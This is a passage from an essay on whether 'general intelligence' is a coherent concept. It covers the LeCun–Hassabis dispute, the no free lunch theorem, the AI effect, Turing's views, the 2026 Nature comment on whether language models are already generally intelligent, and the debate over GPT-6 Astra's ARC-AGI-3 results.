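| Majumdar: meeting set standards on a stated distribution of tasks | Ability at many kinds of task; learning from experience; dependence on circumstances | Intelligence as a quality that someone has wherever they are; differences of degree, since a system either meets the standards or doesn't |

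## Whether any finite mind can be general

Legg and Hutter's measure covers every problem a computer could generate, far more than any person could handle. In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about whether human intelligence, which falls far short of that standard, should be called general.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his complaint that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. He argued that we play chess badly, for example, because we can't hold enough lines of play in memory to search through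 them. LeCun had held this view for years. *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (Choe, 2022) reproduces a Facebook post in which he allowed that human-level AI might be a useful goal but denied that there was any such thing as AGI.

Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and that brains are "extremely general". He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. But he argued that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because brains and foundation models (large AI models trained on very broad data) are approximate Turing machines. He found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk posted that "Demis is right".

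LeCun replied that he and Hassabis disagreed mostly about words, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. He conceded that the brain is Turing complete in theory, meaning that it could carry out any computation, but said it is very inefficient at most computations and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions.

### Counting possible functions

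LeCun had explained the counting argument in an earlier interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun: Benchmarks for Human-Level Intelligence*. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. Suppose that each is either on or off at any moment. A visual task such as spotting a cat is then a function that gives a yes or a no for every possible pattern of fibres. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ patterns, so the number of different functions is

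$$2^{\,2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

(In the interview LeCun gave the number of patterns as the number of functions, which greatly understated his own case.)

By a rough calculation, human brains could compute only a tiny fraction of these functions. A human brain has about $10^{14}$ connections. If 32 bits were enough to describe each one, $3.2\times10^{15}$ bits would describe the whole brain, so there could be at most $2^{3.2\times10^{15}}$ different brains. The exponent in that number has 16 digits, while the exponent in the number of functions has 301,030.

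The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to a fly and to the largest data centre anyone could build. If "general" means being able to compute most functions, nothing finite is general, and the word can't distinguish a person from a chess program. Almost all of these functions are lists of answers with no pattern, so the shortest description of one is about as long as the list. There aren't enough atoms in the observable universe to write it down. Nobody could set such a function as a task, so failing at it isn't a weakness in the way that playing chess badly is.

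LeCun's other example in the interview is more persuasive. A surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles the million fibres in a fixed, random order. No information is lost, and a list of about 2.3 megabytes would be enough to undo the shuffle, so seeing through the device is a highly structured problem. LeCun says the child would still never learn to see as well as other people. Cells in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, and the device would send signals from neighbouring points in the world to cells far apart.

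Nobody has tested this on a child, but artificial networks show the same effect. In a convolutional network, which LeCun helped to develop, each unit looks at a small patch of the picture. This helps with ordinary pictures because nearby points usually belong to the same object, but the advantage disappears if the pixels are shuffled. A network that connects every unit to every pixel learns shuffled pictures as well as ordinary ones, though it usually needs more examples of ordinary pictures than a convolutional network does. Human vision is probably specialised in the same way, and this specialisation matters for problems that have a pattern.

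LeCun also offers an explanation for why we don't notice our limits. We describe a gas by its pressure and temperature and call the rest of its molecules' motion heat, but that motion could have strong structure that we aren't wired to perceive. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence* reports his remark at Columbia University that the problems we can imagine are just the problems we can imagine. This is a tautology, but a useful one, because a mind would feel general to itself however narrow it was. The feeling is therefore not evidence of either generality or narrowness. People discover some of their blind spots, as they did when they found that bats navigate by echoes.

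### The no free lunch theorem

LeCun's side often supports the counting argument with the no free lunch theorem. A case with only eight possible functions is enough to show how it works. Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, and the answer for each is yes or no:

| Function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no |
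| 5 | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes |
| 8 | no | no | no |

A learner sees that the answer is yes for A and no for B, and has to guess the answer for C. Only functions 3 and 4 fit what it has seen. One gives yes for C and the other gives no, so either guess is right for one of the two. The same happens whatever the first two answers are. Averaged over all eight functions, a learner that uses the answers for A and B does no better on C than one that tosses a coin.

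*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proves the general version by the same kind of counting. If there are $n$ inputs and $k$ possible answers, and the learner has seen the answers for $m$ of the inputs, then $k^{n-m}$ functions fit what it has seen. Each possible answer for an unseen input is right for $k^{n-m-1}$ of those functions, or $1/k$ of them.

The paper shows that the same counting applies to whole problems as well as to inputs. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, a learner can infer nothing about the next problem from the kinds that came up before.

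The same limit applies to evolution. In the paper's thought experiment, each creature in a vast population is born with a fixed function that turns any of 19 inputs into one of 19 outputs. Each day brings one input, and only the creatures that give the right output survive. After three days, all the survivors have a perfect record. But if the original population contained every possible function in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will get a new input right on the fourth day, the same as by chance. Selection can strengthen a population's bias towards some functions, but the bias has to be there from the start.

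*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that researchers often cite the no free lunch theorem as proof that no general-purpose learning algorithm exists and that people should concentrate on particular fields. Majumdar uses the theorem to support the view that generality is relative to a set of tasks, since a learner that does well on some functions must do badly on others.

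### Why real problems are different

The theorem depends on counting every function equally. Suppose instead that functions 1 and 8, which give the same answer for every input, each come up 35 per cent of the time, and the other six 5 per cent each. A learner that guesses that C will match A and B when those two agree, and tosses a coin when they don't, will be right 80 per cent of the time. A learner that guesses the opposite when A and B agree, and otherwise also tosses a coin, will be right only 20 per cent of the time. Both would be right 50 per cent of the time if the eight functions were equally common.

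*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor* illustrates how strange that equal weighting would be. A person who treated all sequences of colours as equally likely would think the sky as likely to be green tomorrow as blue, even if it had been blue for a thousand years.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems share a kind of structure that a single learner can use. Almost all possible sets of data are like long random strings, which can hardly be compressed. At most about one in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits. Real data are much more compressible. The researchers trained networks to name the objects in two standard collections of pictures, then used the networks to compress the list of correct names. The compressed version was far shorter than the plain list, even when they included the size of the network and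 the code needed to unpack the names. This would be almost impossible if the names had been assigned at random.

Goldblum and colleagues also gave convolutional networks tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turning each entry into a pixel. The tables have none of the spatial structure these networks were designed for, but the networks still learned patterns that held for new cases. Language models were more likely to produce simple number sequences than complex ones even before training, when their connections were still random. They conclude that a flexible learner with a bias toward simplicity can handle many unrelated kinds of problem, and that this explains why a few designs have replaced the separate programs researchers once wrote for vision, speech and language.

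These results undermine the claim that every kind of problem needs its own learner, but they don't show that one learner is best at everything. A vision network can beat chance at predicting airline delays and still do worse than a program designed for tabular data.

No amount of data can prove from scratch that the world will stay simple enough to learn, because a learner needs some prior preference before it can learn anything from data. But everyone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow has such a preference, and LeCun and Hassabis both build systems that rely on one. Majumdar is right that a good learner must do badly on some other set of functions, but almost all of those could be patternless functions that nobody will ever meet. We therefore can't determine from the theorem whether a mind suited to the actual world is broad or narrow, and Hassabis could accept the theorem without giving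 up his position.

### What Turing machines can and can't learn

Hassabis's argument also proves less than it seems to. Turing based his machine on a clerk doing sums on squared paper. The machine reads one symbol on a tape, looks it up in a fixed table of rules, writes a new symbol, moves one square and repeats. Some of these machines are universal, which means they can read another machine's rules from the tape and behave exactly like that machine. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper could do the same.

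An ordinary laptop with enough memory also has this universality, so it can't be what makes a brain general. Universality also doesn't account for speed, which was LeCun's objection. A person carrying out one step per second would need about 32 years for a billion steps, which a phone finishes in about a second.

Hassabis said not only that brains can compute anything, but that such an architecture could *learn* anything computable. There is a simple argument against this second claim. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, someone can write a second program that runs the first and prints the opposite of each prediction. The second program's output is computable, but the first program gets every digit wrong, however long the sequence runs. Giving the first program more memory doesn't help, because someone can write a new second program that runs the improved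 version. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this type against Rudolf Carnap's theory of induction in 1963.

Being a Turing machine doesn't guarantee that a system can find the right program from experience, which is the hard part. A defender of Hassabis could say that learning includes being taught, since a person shown the second program could follow it and print the right digits, but a laptop can also run any program someone gives it.

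LeCun and three co-authors replied to Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They deny confusing general with universal intelligence and say that humans have neither. Even if brains are roughly Turing complete, they argue, limits on memory, time and attention let us handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". This returns to the standard of counting possible functions, which every finite system fails. Hassabis's remark about the invention of chess is more useful than his appeal to Turing, because inventing chess is something that people have done and other animals haven't.

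### Learning what evolution never prepared us for

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), develop that idea in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the book's website. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles deep. Humans have flown faster and gone deeper in metal craft they designed. Evolution can't have given us special instincts for this, because our distant ancestors never had to build anything much more complicated than a spear. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that evolution somehow made people good at solving problems in a broad sense.

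They don't claim that this ability is universal. They accept that people can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs, and they treat generality as a matter of degree. Deep Blue could play chess but not even a simpler board game. The algorithms behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, could also learn to play chess and Atari games very well, though they couldn't drive to the shop and buy milk. This example shows the generality of a learning method, not of a trained network, because DeepMind's researchers trained a separate network for each game and the one that played Go couldn't play chess.

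Yudkowsky and Soares would judge how general a system is by how much it can learn, regardless of what it already knows. They compare two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the route from her house to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere and avoid the traffic at rush hour. A town with 20 places has 190 pairs of places to travel between, and a single map covers them all. Some learning can be reused in this way, which might be how a finite mind deals with far more situations than it could store one by one.

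This is a plausible picture of generality, but they admit that "there isn't yet a mature formal theory of 'generality.'" They describe a more general intelligence as one that can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, but say they don't know how to count environments or challenges. Without such a count, it is hard to compare a person's generality with a bat's, since each can do things the other can't.

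No single person could design a submarine without centuries of other people's discoveries, and a human raised alone would probably not invent much beyond a spear. Some of the generality that Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to human minds may belong to large groups of people who write things down. Culture can't be the whole explanation, though, because mice have lived among people and their books for centuries without acquiring any of this knowledge.

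### Exploring, exploiting and caring

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, doubts that general intelligence exists, in people or machines. She argues that minds need several abilities that interfere with one another, such as exploring (trying things to find out how the world works) and exploiting (using what one already knows to get results).

Suppose a visitor to a city knows a restaurant that deserves 7 out of 10, and a new one is equally likely to deserve 4 or 9. On the last night of the trip she should go back to the old one, because the new one is worth only 6.5 on average. With ten nights left she should try the new one and then keep going to whichever is better. She can expect a total of 78.5 points that way, compared with 70 if she never tries it.

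In *Childhood as a Solution to Explore–Exploit Tensions* (2020), Gopnik proposes that humans handle this conflict by dividing it between stages of life. Children are free to explore because adults feed and protect them, and adults exploit what they learned as children. Liquin and Gopnik (2022) tested the idea with a game in which trying an object won or lost points according to a hidden rule. Players who avoided every object they expected to lose points on never discovered that their first guess about the rule was wrong. Young children explored more than adults and learned the true rule better, even though they expected to lose points by exploring.

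Gopnik thinks caring for others is a distinct kind of intelligence, and one that accounts of AI mostly leave out. A parent or teacher uses time and knowledge to help another person pursue their own goals, which may not be the ones the parent or teacher would have chosen. The abilities to find things out and to get results for oneself don't explain how to do this well.

The children's results count against a simple ranking, since the adults were better at protecting their points but worse at learning the rule. However, the same mind can be capable of two conflicting strategies. The visitor in the restaurant example can work out which one suits the time she has left. Gopnik's case also needs the claim that whatever makes a brain good at open-minded search makes it worse at quick, effective action. That may well be true of brains, which develop slowly and can't easily be returned to an earlier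 state, but a company can keep an exploratory copy of a program and a cautious one, and run them together.

### Aiming for adaptable specialists

LeCun and his co-authors published their alternative in February 2026. They argue that researchers should stop aiming for AGI and instead aim for *superhuman adaptable intelligence* (SAI), which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

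Some critics of the concept of general intelligence begin by denying that humans are a model of generality. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but any good program beats him easily, so they say he is good at chess only by human standards. The programs may also be poor compared with perfect play. "Good at chess" always involves a comparison, whether the player is a human or a program. The critics' better point is that people often define generality by a list of human tasks and then conclude that humans are general.

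Their case for specialising rests mainly on limited resources. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will beat it. They call this a restatement of the no free lunch theorem, but it is a separate argument, because the theorem would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy. The energy argument works only if tasks don't share what they need, and many do, as when someone who has learned to read uses the same skill for cookery books and contracts.

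They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but point out that tasks can also compete for space in a network, so that learning one worsens performance on another. Researchers call this *negative transfer*. Their main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and owes much of its success to a design and training made for that one problem. They conclude that we should want one AI to fold proteins and a different one to fold laundry. They say this is compatible with Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. Developers may need less and less knowledge of proteins, yet still get the best results by training a system only on proteins.

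Some large models already send each query to a specialised part of the network. LeCun and his co-authors take this as a concession that specialisation wins. It could equally be a way to build a general system, as Minsky would have said, because the user still deals with one system that does all the tasks.

SAI itself requires a great deal of generality. A machine that could learn to beat people at everything people can do would satisfy most definitions of AGI, and SAI is broader than many of them because it also requires learning useful non-human tasks. The definition excludes useless tasks to keep the goal achievable, but it leaves "utility" undefined, so somebody will have to decide which tasks are useful.

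Speed is also harder to measure than they suggest. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 in little calendar time but needed a very large number of games to do it. A system that already had a skill would seem to acquire it instantly, unless the tester accounted for prior knowledge, as Chollet does.

### Which disagreements are about words

A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, noticed that LeCun denies there is any such thing as AGI but expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". Most people would call that AGI. Replacing "general" with a longer description removes much of the dispute. LeCun and Hassabis agree that humans can learn a very wide range of the things people do, and that humans can't efficiently learn every computable function. Whether to call the first ability "general" is a question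 about words. LeCun prefers "human-level AI" or "advanced machine intelligence".

The choice of word can still affect what people build. LeCun and his co-authors argue that treating humans as fully general encourages researchers to imitate them and to neglect useful tasks that no human can do. This is a reasonable worry, although Hassabis's broad idea of human intelligence didn't stop his company from building AlphaFold, a specialized system.

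Whether specialists beat generalists is a factual question that researchers could test without mentioning generality. They could give two systems the same computing power and protein data, then train one on proteins alone and the other on language, vision and chemistry as well. Comparing how well the two predicted proteins would show whether the other subjects helped the second system or competed for its resources. The answer might well differ between proteins and law, or change as systems get larger, and neither the no free lunch theorem nor Turing's work predicts it.

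The two men also disagree about methods and dates. In January 2026 LeCun said that AI would never reach human level "by training on text only", and Fortune (2026) reports that his new company hopes to learn models of the physical world from video. A few months later Hassabis said that AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. Someone could agree with LeCun that humans are specialised and still accept Hassabis's date, because a machine can match specialised human abilities without being universal.

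## What "true" and "real" add to the word "intelligence"

LeCun and Hassabis disagreed about the word "general". Many other arguments about AI depend on "true" or "real", as when someone accepts that a machine has solved a hard problem but denies that it is truly intelligent. Early uses of these words include "truly intelligent machine" in the Dartmouth proposal and Goertzel's working title "Real AI".

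J. L. Austin, a philosopher at Oxford, examined the word "real" in lectures published after his death as *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962). He pointed out that a real duck has no extra quality that a duck lacks. Someone who says "That's a real duck" is ruling out a decoy, a toy or a picture, and a listener with no idea which one the speaker means learns nothing from the word. What "real" rules out also changes with the noun. Real cream isn't synthetic, and the real colour of someone's hair is its colour without dye. Austin concluded that no general test separates real things from unreal ones.

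J. L. Austin put "true" and "genuine" in the same family as "real", and "artificial" among their opposites. But "artificial" can mean either fake, as in artificial flowers, or manufactured, as in artificial light, which is still real light. We can't tell from the name "artificial intelligence" which meaning applies.

### What "true intelligence" rules out

People who deny that a machine has true intelligence may have any of at least five faults in mind:

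| Fault | Example | How to find out whether a system has it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up stored answers | A table with a reply ready for every possible conversation | Examine how it produces its answers |
| Narrow skill | A pocket calculator | Try it on other kinds of task |
| Imitation without understanding | A student who recites a proof but can't use it | Ask it new questions, though some critics say no behaviour could settle this |
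| Costly learning | A program that needs 45,000 years of practice at a video game | Measure the data, time and energy it uses |
| Lack of consciousness | A machine that talks about pain but feels nothing | There is no agreed test |

The philosopher Tim Maudlin revived an old thought experiment, the look-up table, in the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. A large enough table could give a sensible reply at every point in a typed conversation, but Maudlin says that only the people who wrote it would be intelligent. Nobody could build such a table, because a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $10^{300}$ strings of 100 words and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. That doesn't affect Maudlin's point that good answers alone don't prove intelligence. Legg and Hutter, who define intelligence by results, would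 call the same table highly intelligent.

Other critics have different faults in mind. The philosopher Edward Feser compares AI to stage magic, because a trick never becomes real magic, however convincing it is. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, which ranks AI systems on Chollet's puzzles, true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". A system could meet this standard and still be a trick in Feser's sense, or it could understand what it was doing but need an enormous amount of electricity. The claim that a machine isn't truly intelligent is therefore unclear until the critic says what the machine lacks.

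Austin's account may not cover every use of these words. Miners could ask whether a nugget was real gold long before anyone knew about atoms, because they meant the same stuff as their existing samples, whatever that turned out to be. Maudlin treats intelligence similarly. We start with what we ourselves do in certain cases, and attribute intelligence to others when we think they are doing something "appropriately similar", although nobody yet knows how the brain does it. On this view, "true intelligence" can have a definite meaning before anyone can say what it is.

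This works for gold because all gold has the same atomic structure. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look alike. If Minsky was right that human intelligence comes from many different processes, it resembles jade more than gold. Anyone who requires a machine to be "appropriately similar" to us would then have to say in which respect.

### Chess and the AI effect

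People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a habit known as the *AI effect*. The Scientific American headline *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* is a fair summary. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is often credited with a shorter version, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

Chess is the standard example. In 1958 Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, and few people concluded that it was intelligent. In the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between humans and machines after every advance, including those in chess and Go, to keep the two "firmly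 apart".

One interpretation of the AI effect is that people move the boundary of what counts as intelligence to protect their own status. Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, thinks the subject is emotionally charged because it threatens the belief that humans are uniquely intelligent. If so, we would expect people to downgrade any ability a machine acquires, however the machine performs it.

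On the other reading, people learned something about chess. Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but a program could play chess without deep thought, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. His prediction had proved false, and he was right to change his mind.

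His mistake was reasonable. People who play chess very well can also hold a conversation and learn other games, so a person's skill at chess is good evidence of wider abilities. The same inference failed for Deep Blue, which couldn't play even a simpler board game. People who refused to call it intelligent for this reason were pointing to a real limitation that anyone could check.

People who deny that a machine has "true" intelligence may have learned that a task needs less intelligence than they thought, or they may be protecting the boundary between humans and machines, or both. If they have learned something about the task, they can say what the machine lacks and what would change their minds. If they can't, or if they name a new missing ability each time a machine acquires the last one, they are more likely to be protecting the boundary. Deep Blue could be dismissed because it only played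 chess, but that objection is harder to make against a system that can also write a contract and prove a theorem.

### Turing on the word "intelligence"

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing gave a further explanation, which doesn't depend on human pride. He called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we are hardly tempted to think it intelligent. So one person may consider a machine intelligent while another, who has worked out its rules, does not.

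Turing illustrated this with chess. A poor player exchanges moves with an opponent in another room, who is either another poor player or someone following written rules for choosing moves, which Turing called a paper machine. He said the first player may find it quite hard to tell which, and that he had done a version of the experiment himself. The person working the paper machine has no such difficulty, because they know where its moves come from.

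If Turing was right, we should be slower to withdraw the word "intelligence" from today's language models, because not even their developers can explain their behaviour in detail. Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist at San Diego, says we "do not understand why we were successful" in building them. Many people still deny that the models are intelligent because they know in outline that a model predicts the next piece of text. This doesn't let them predict what the model will say, so Turing's explanation fits these people less well than it fits the operator of the paper machine.

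Turing's better-known paper of 1950 begins with the question "Can machines think?" Rapaport (2026) explains in *Has AI Succeeded?* that Turing thought it dangerous to answer by looking at the normal use of "machine" and "think", and absurd to settle it with a survey. Turing called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

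Rapaport suggests an unstated reason for avoiding common usage. In 1950, "machines can think" was close to a contradiction in terms. As late as 1958, one definition of "machine" in a large Merriam-Webster dictionary described machines as unintelligent. A survey would have recorded this convention but nothing about what computers could do.

Turing also predicted that, by the end of the twentieth century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". Rapaport thinks half of this has happened. Ordinary users now ask language models for advice and accept the answers as they would accept an expert's, but educated opinion remains divided. The word "computer" has already changed in a similar way, since it once meant a person who did calculations. Rapaport adds that people may stop caring whether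 such words are literally correct, as they have with smartphones, which aren't really smart.

A change in usage would not show that the people who disagreed with Turing were wrong. If "think" comes to cover what language models do, someone who says in 2050 that machines think needn't be contradicting someone who denied it in 1950, because they might mean different things by the word.

### The *Nature* comment of February 2026

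Turing's prediction was publicly tested when Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current language models have general intelligence. The four academics come from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities, and illustrate "sufficient" with clear cases such as a human being, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which lacks it.

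In a University of California article about the comment, Johnson lists four things that they say general intelligence doesn't require: perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like design and superhuman ability. They sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest includes ordinary conversation, the next includes gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. They conclude that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

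Many of the replies accept these results but object to the use of the word. On Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do nearly every cognitive task that people can do. They later dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. If the range of human abilities defines general intelligence, they can't exclude the control of movement on the grounds that it is human. The dispute was over whether using one's hands is a cognitive task.

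Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't form independent goals, and compare them to the oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner objects that a generally intelligent system plausibly has to form new goals in new situations and adapt as it pursues them. Chen and colleagues also say that people would call a disembodied alien or a brain in a vat intelligent, and Conner answers that being intelligent may not be the same as being *generally* intelligent. The two sides describe the systems of February 2026 in the same way but disagree about what counts as general intelligence.

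The argument about learning is similar. Elisa Freschi objects that infants learn a language from a tiny fraction of the text a model needs. Chen and colleagues had already answered that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one year. This is true, but on Hand's account of the everyday word, the one who took a year is probably more intelligent. Chen and colleagues use "intelligence" to mean what someone can do, whereas Freschi uses it to mean how they acquired that ability.

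Maudlin's criticism raises the factual question of whether behaviour is good evidence of intelligence, which he argues depends on what else we know about the behaviour's source. In a grocery shop, a quick look is enough to tell that something is a fruit. It would no longer be enough if we learned that many people had been working hard to make things that only look like fruit. He therefore thinks it is sound reasoning, not bias, to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person.

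This is a good argument for looking inside the models, but it doesn't show what we would find there. In the comments on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one contributor cites studies that found parts of language models applying recognisable procedures to patterns new to the model, but also cites evidence against models having a systematic internal picture of the world. More studies of this kind could change the mind of someone who agrees with Maudlin, but they wouldn't matter to someone who defines intelligence purely by results.

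*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) goes further than Maudlin. Chen and colleagues rely on *functionalism*, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Salvaggio says engineers have designed language models to deceive functionalists, so it is circular to build a system to pass certain tests and then treat its success as proof of thought. By this argument, if a model passes the bar exam, we should say only that it behaves "as if" it knows the law.

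In Austin's terms, Salvaggio thinks the models are decoys. The argument is strong when the evidence is that a model sounds human. Johnson reports that judges in a 2025 experiment took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual people. The model had learned from a vast amount of human writing, so this result reveals little about how it works. The argument is weaker when a model produces a proof, because a proof is correct or incorrect regardless of the impression it makes. Salvaggio accepts something like this for programming, where a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

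Salvaggio also makes the factual claim that language models only rearrange language and that any new knowledge comes from the user's prompt and interpretation. Later results count against this. Mathematicians already knew that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 240 apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's new model helped reduce that figure to 186. It is hard to see how rearranging the words of the question could produce this result.

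In *Turing cycles*, P. D. Magnus objects to the question itself because human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. Magnus adds that the term "AGI" makes readers think of science-fiction robots, and that it became necessary only because companies had begun to call all machine learning "AI". This history is partly wrong, since the term is older than that marketing, but readers may still associate it with robots like C-3PO.

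Chen and colleagues don't really answer Magnus. They set aside the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in humans as "too disconnected from most AI discourse", in a passage Kenny Easwaran drew attention to. LeCun had publicly defended that view only two months before.

### OpenAI and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He predicted, in a fuller quotation in The Verge's *OpenAI’s next big AI model has ‘entered the AGI era’* (2026), that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model.

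News reports differed over whether this was the company's position. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) wrote that OpenAI said the model likely marked the onset of AGI. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, Horne (2026) wrote that the company wasn't officially calling it AGI. On OpenAI's launch page, "AGI" appears only in test names.

The most striking of those tests was ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to find out by experiment how each game works and what the goal is. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra got 62.7 per cent with the standard software, which lets a model keep any notes it writes, and 99.9 per cent with software that also preserved its reasoning from one turn to the next.

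Nobody disputes either number, but it is an open question whether the software that gives a model its memory is part of the system whose intelligence we are judging. OpenAI says the second arrangement is closer to how people use the model and doesn't specifically target the test. A commenter on Leiter Reports had raised the general problem in February by asking what "it" refers to when we ask whether a language model is intelligent: one version of the model, one conversation, or all the activity on the company's computers. We seldom have this problem with people, since each person has one body and one memory.

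ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In these games, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. But the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000, and counting actions leaves out the model's training data. Astra is more efficient than people when measured by actions, but whether it is more efficient overall depends on whether we also count money and training data.

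The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the test's creators do not claim that Astra is AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) agrees that success on the test doesn't prove that it is. He calls the model a genuine advance and welcomes its ability to build symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar games. He says the key question is how robust that ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. This disagreement is about facts, and people can settle it by giving Astra such tasks.

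Musser asked three researchers for their views, and each applied a different test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tests for range, which he separates from level of ability. He considers a calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general even though they were barely articulate. He thinks AGI arrived with those models, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do, and he made the same argument in a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig.

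Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, says a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple query. It would be more compact than a human, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. No human could meet this standard, since it requires a system to be much better than humans. This may be an excellent goal for research, but it can't be what people mean when they say that humans have general intelligence.

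Goertzel looks for originality. He told Musser that Astra helps him get more done but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Presumably many of his colleagues can't do anything he couldn't do either, yet he wouldn't deny that they have general intelligence. His remark is also only about his own use of the model, and he probably couldn't have found the new result about prime numbers. He might reply that a creative spark is more than solving a problem someone else posed, but he would then need to say how we could recognise one.

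These three positions include some factual claims that researchers could test. Agüera y Arcas says that language and reasoning can't be cleanly separated in a language model, although they can in people, since some people who lose their speech after brain damage can still do mathematics. Researchers could test this by disabling parts of a model and seeing which abilities it loses. They could also measure how much text a model needs to reach a given skill, as Bach's test requires. But even if Agüera y Arcas accepted that language models learn very inefficiently, and Bach accepted that they have an enormous range, they would still disagree by years about when AGI arrived, or about whether it has arrived at all.

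## The argument that general intelligence is an unwarranted abstraction

Some critics think that disputes like the one between Agüera y Arcas and Bach arise because "general intelligence" has no settled meaning once researchers take it away from the situations in which people learned the word "intelligent". Different critics supply different parts of the case, which together look like this:

1. The word "intelligence" gets its meaning from how people use it with one another.
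2. That use depends on human purposes, on comparisons, and on settings that the speakers share.
3. Researchers who speak of general intelligence leave these things out.
4. Once they have done so, nothing else fixes what the word means.
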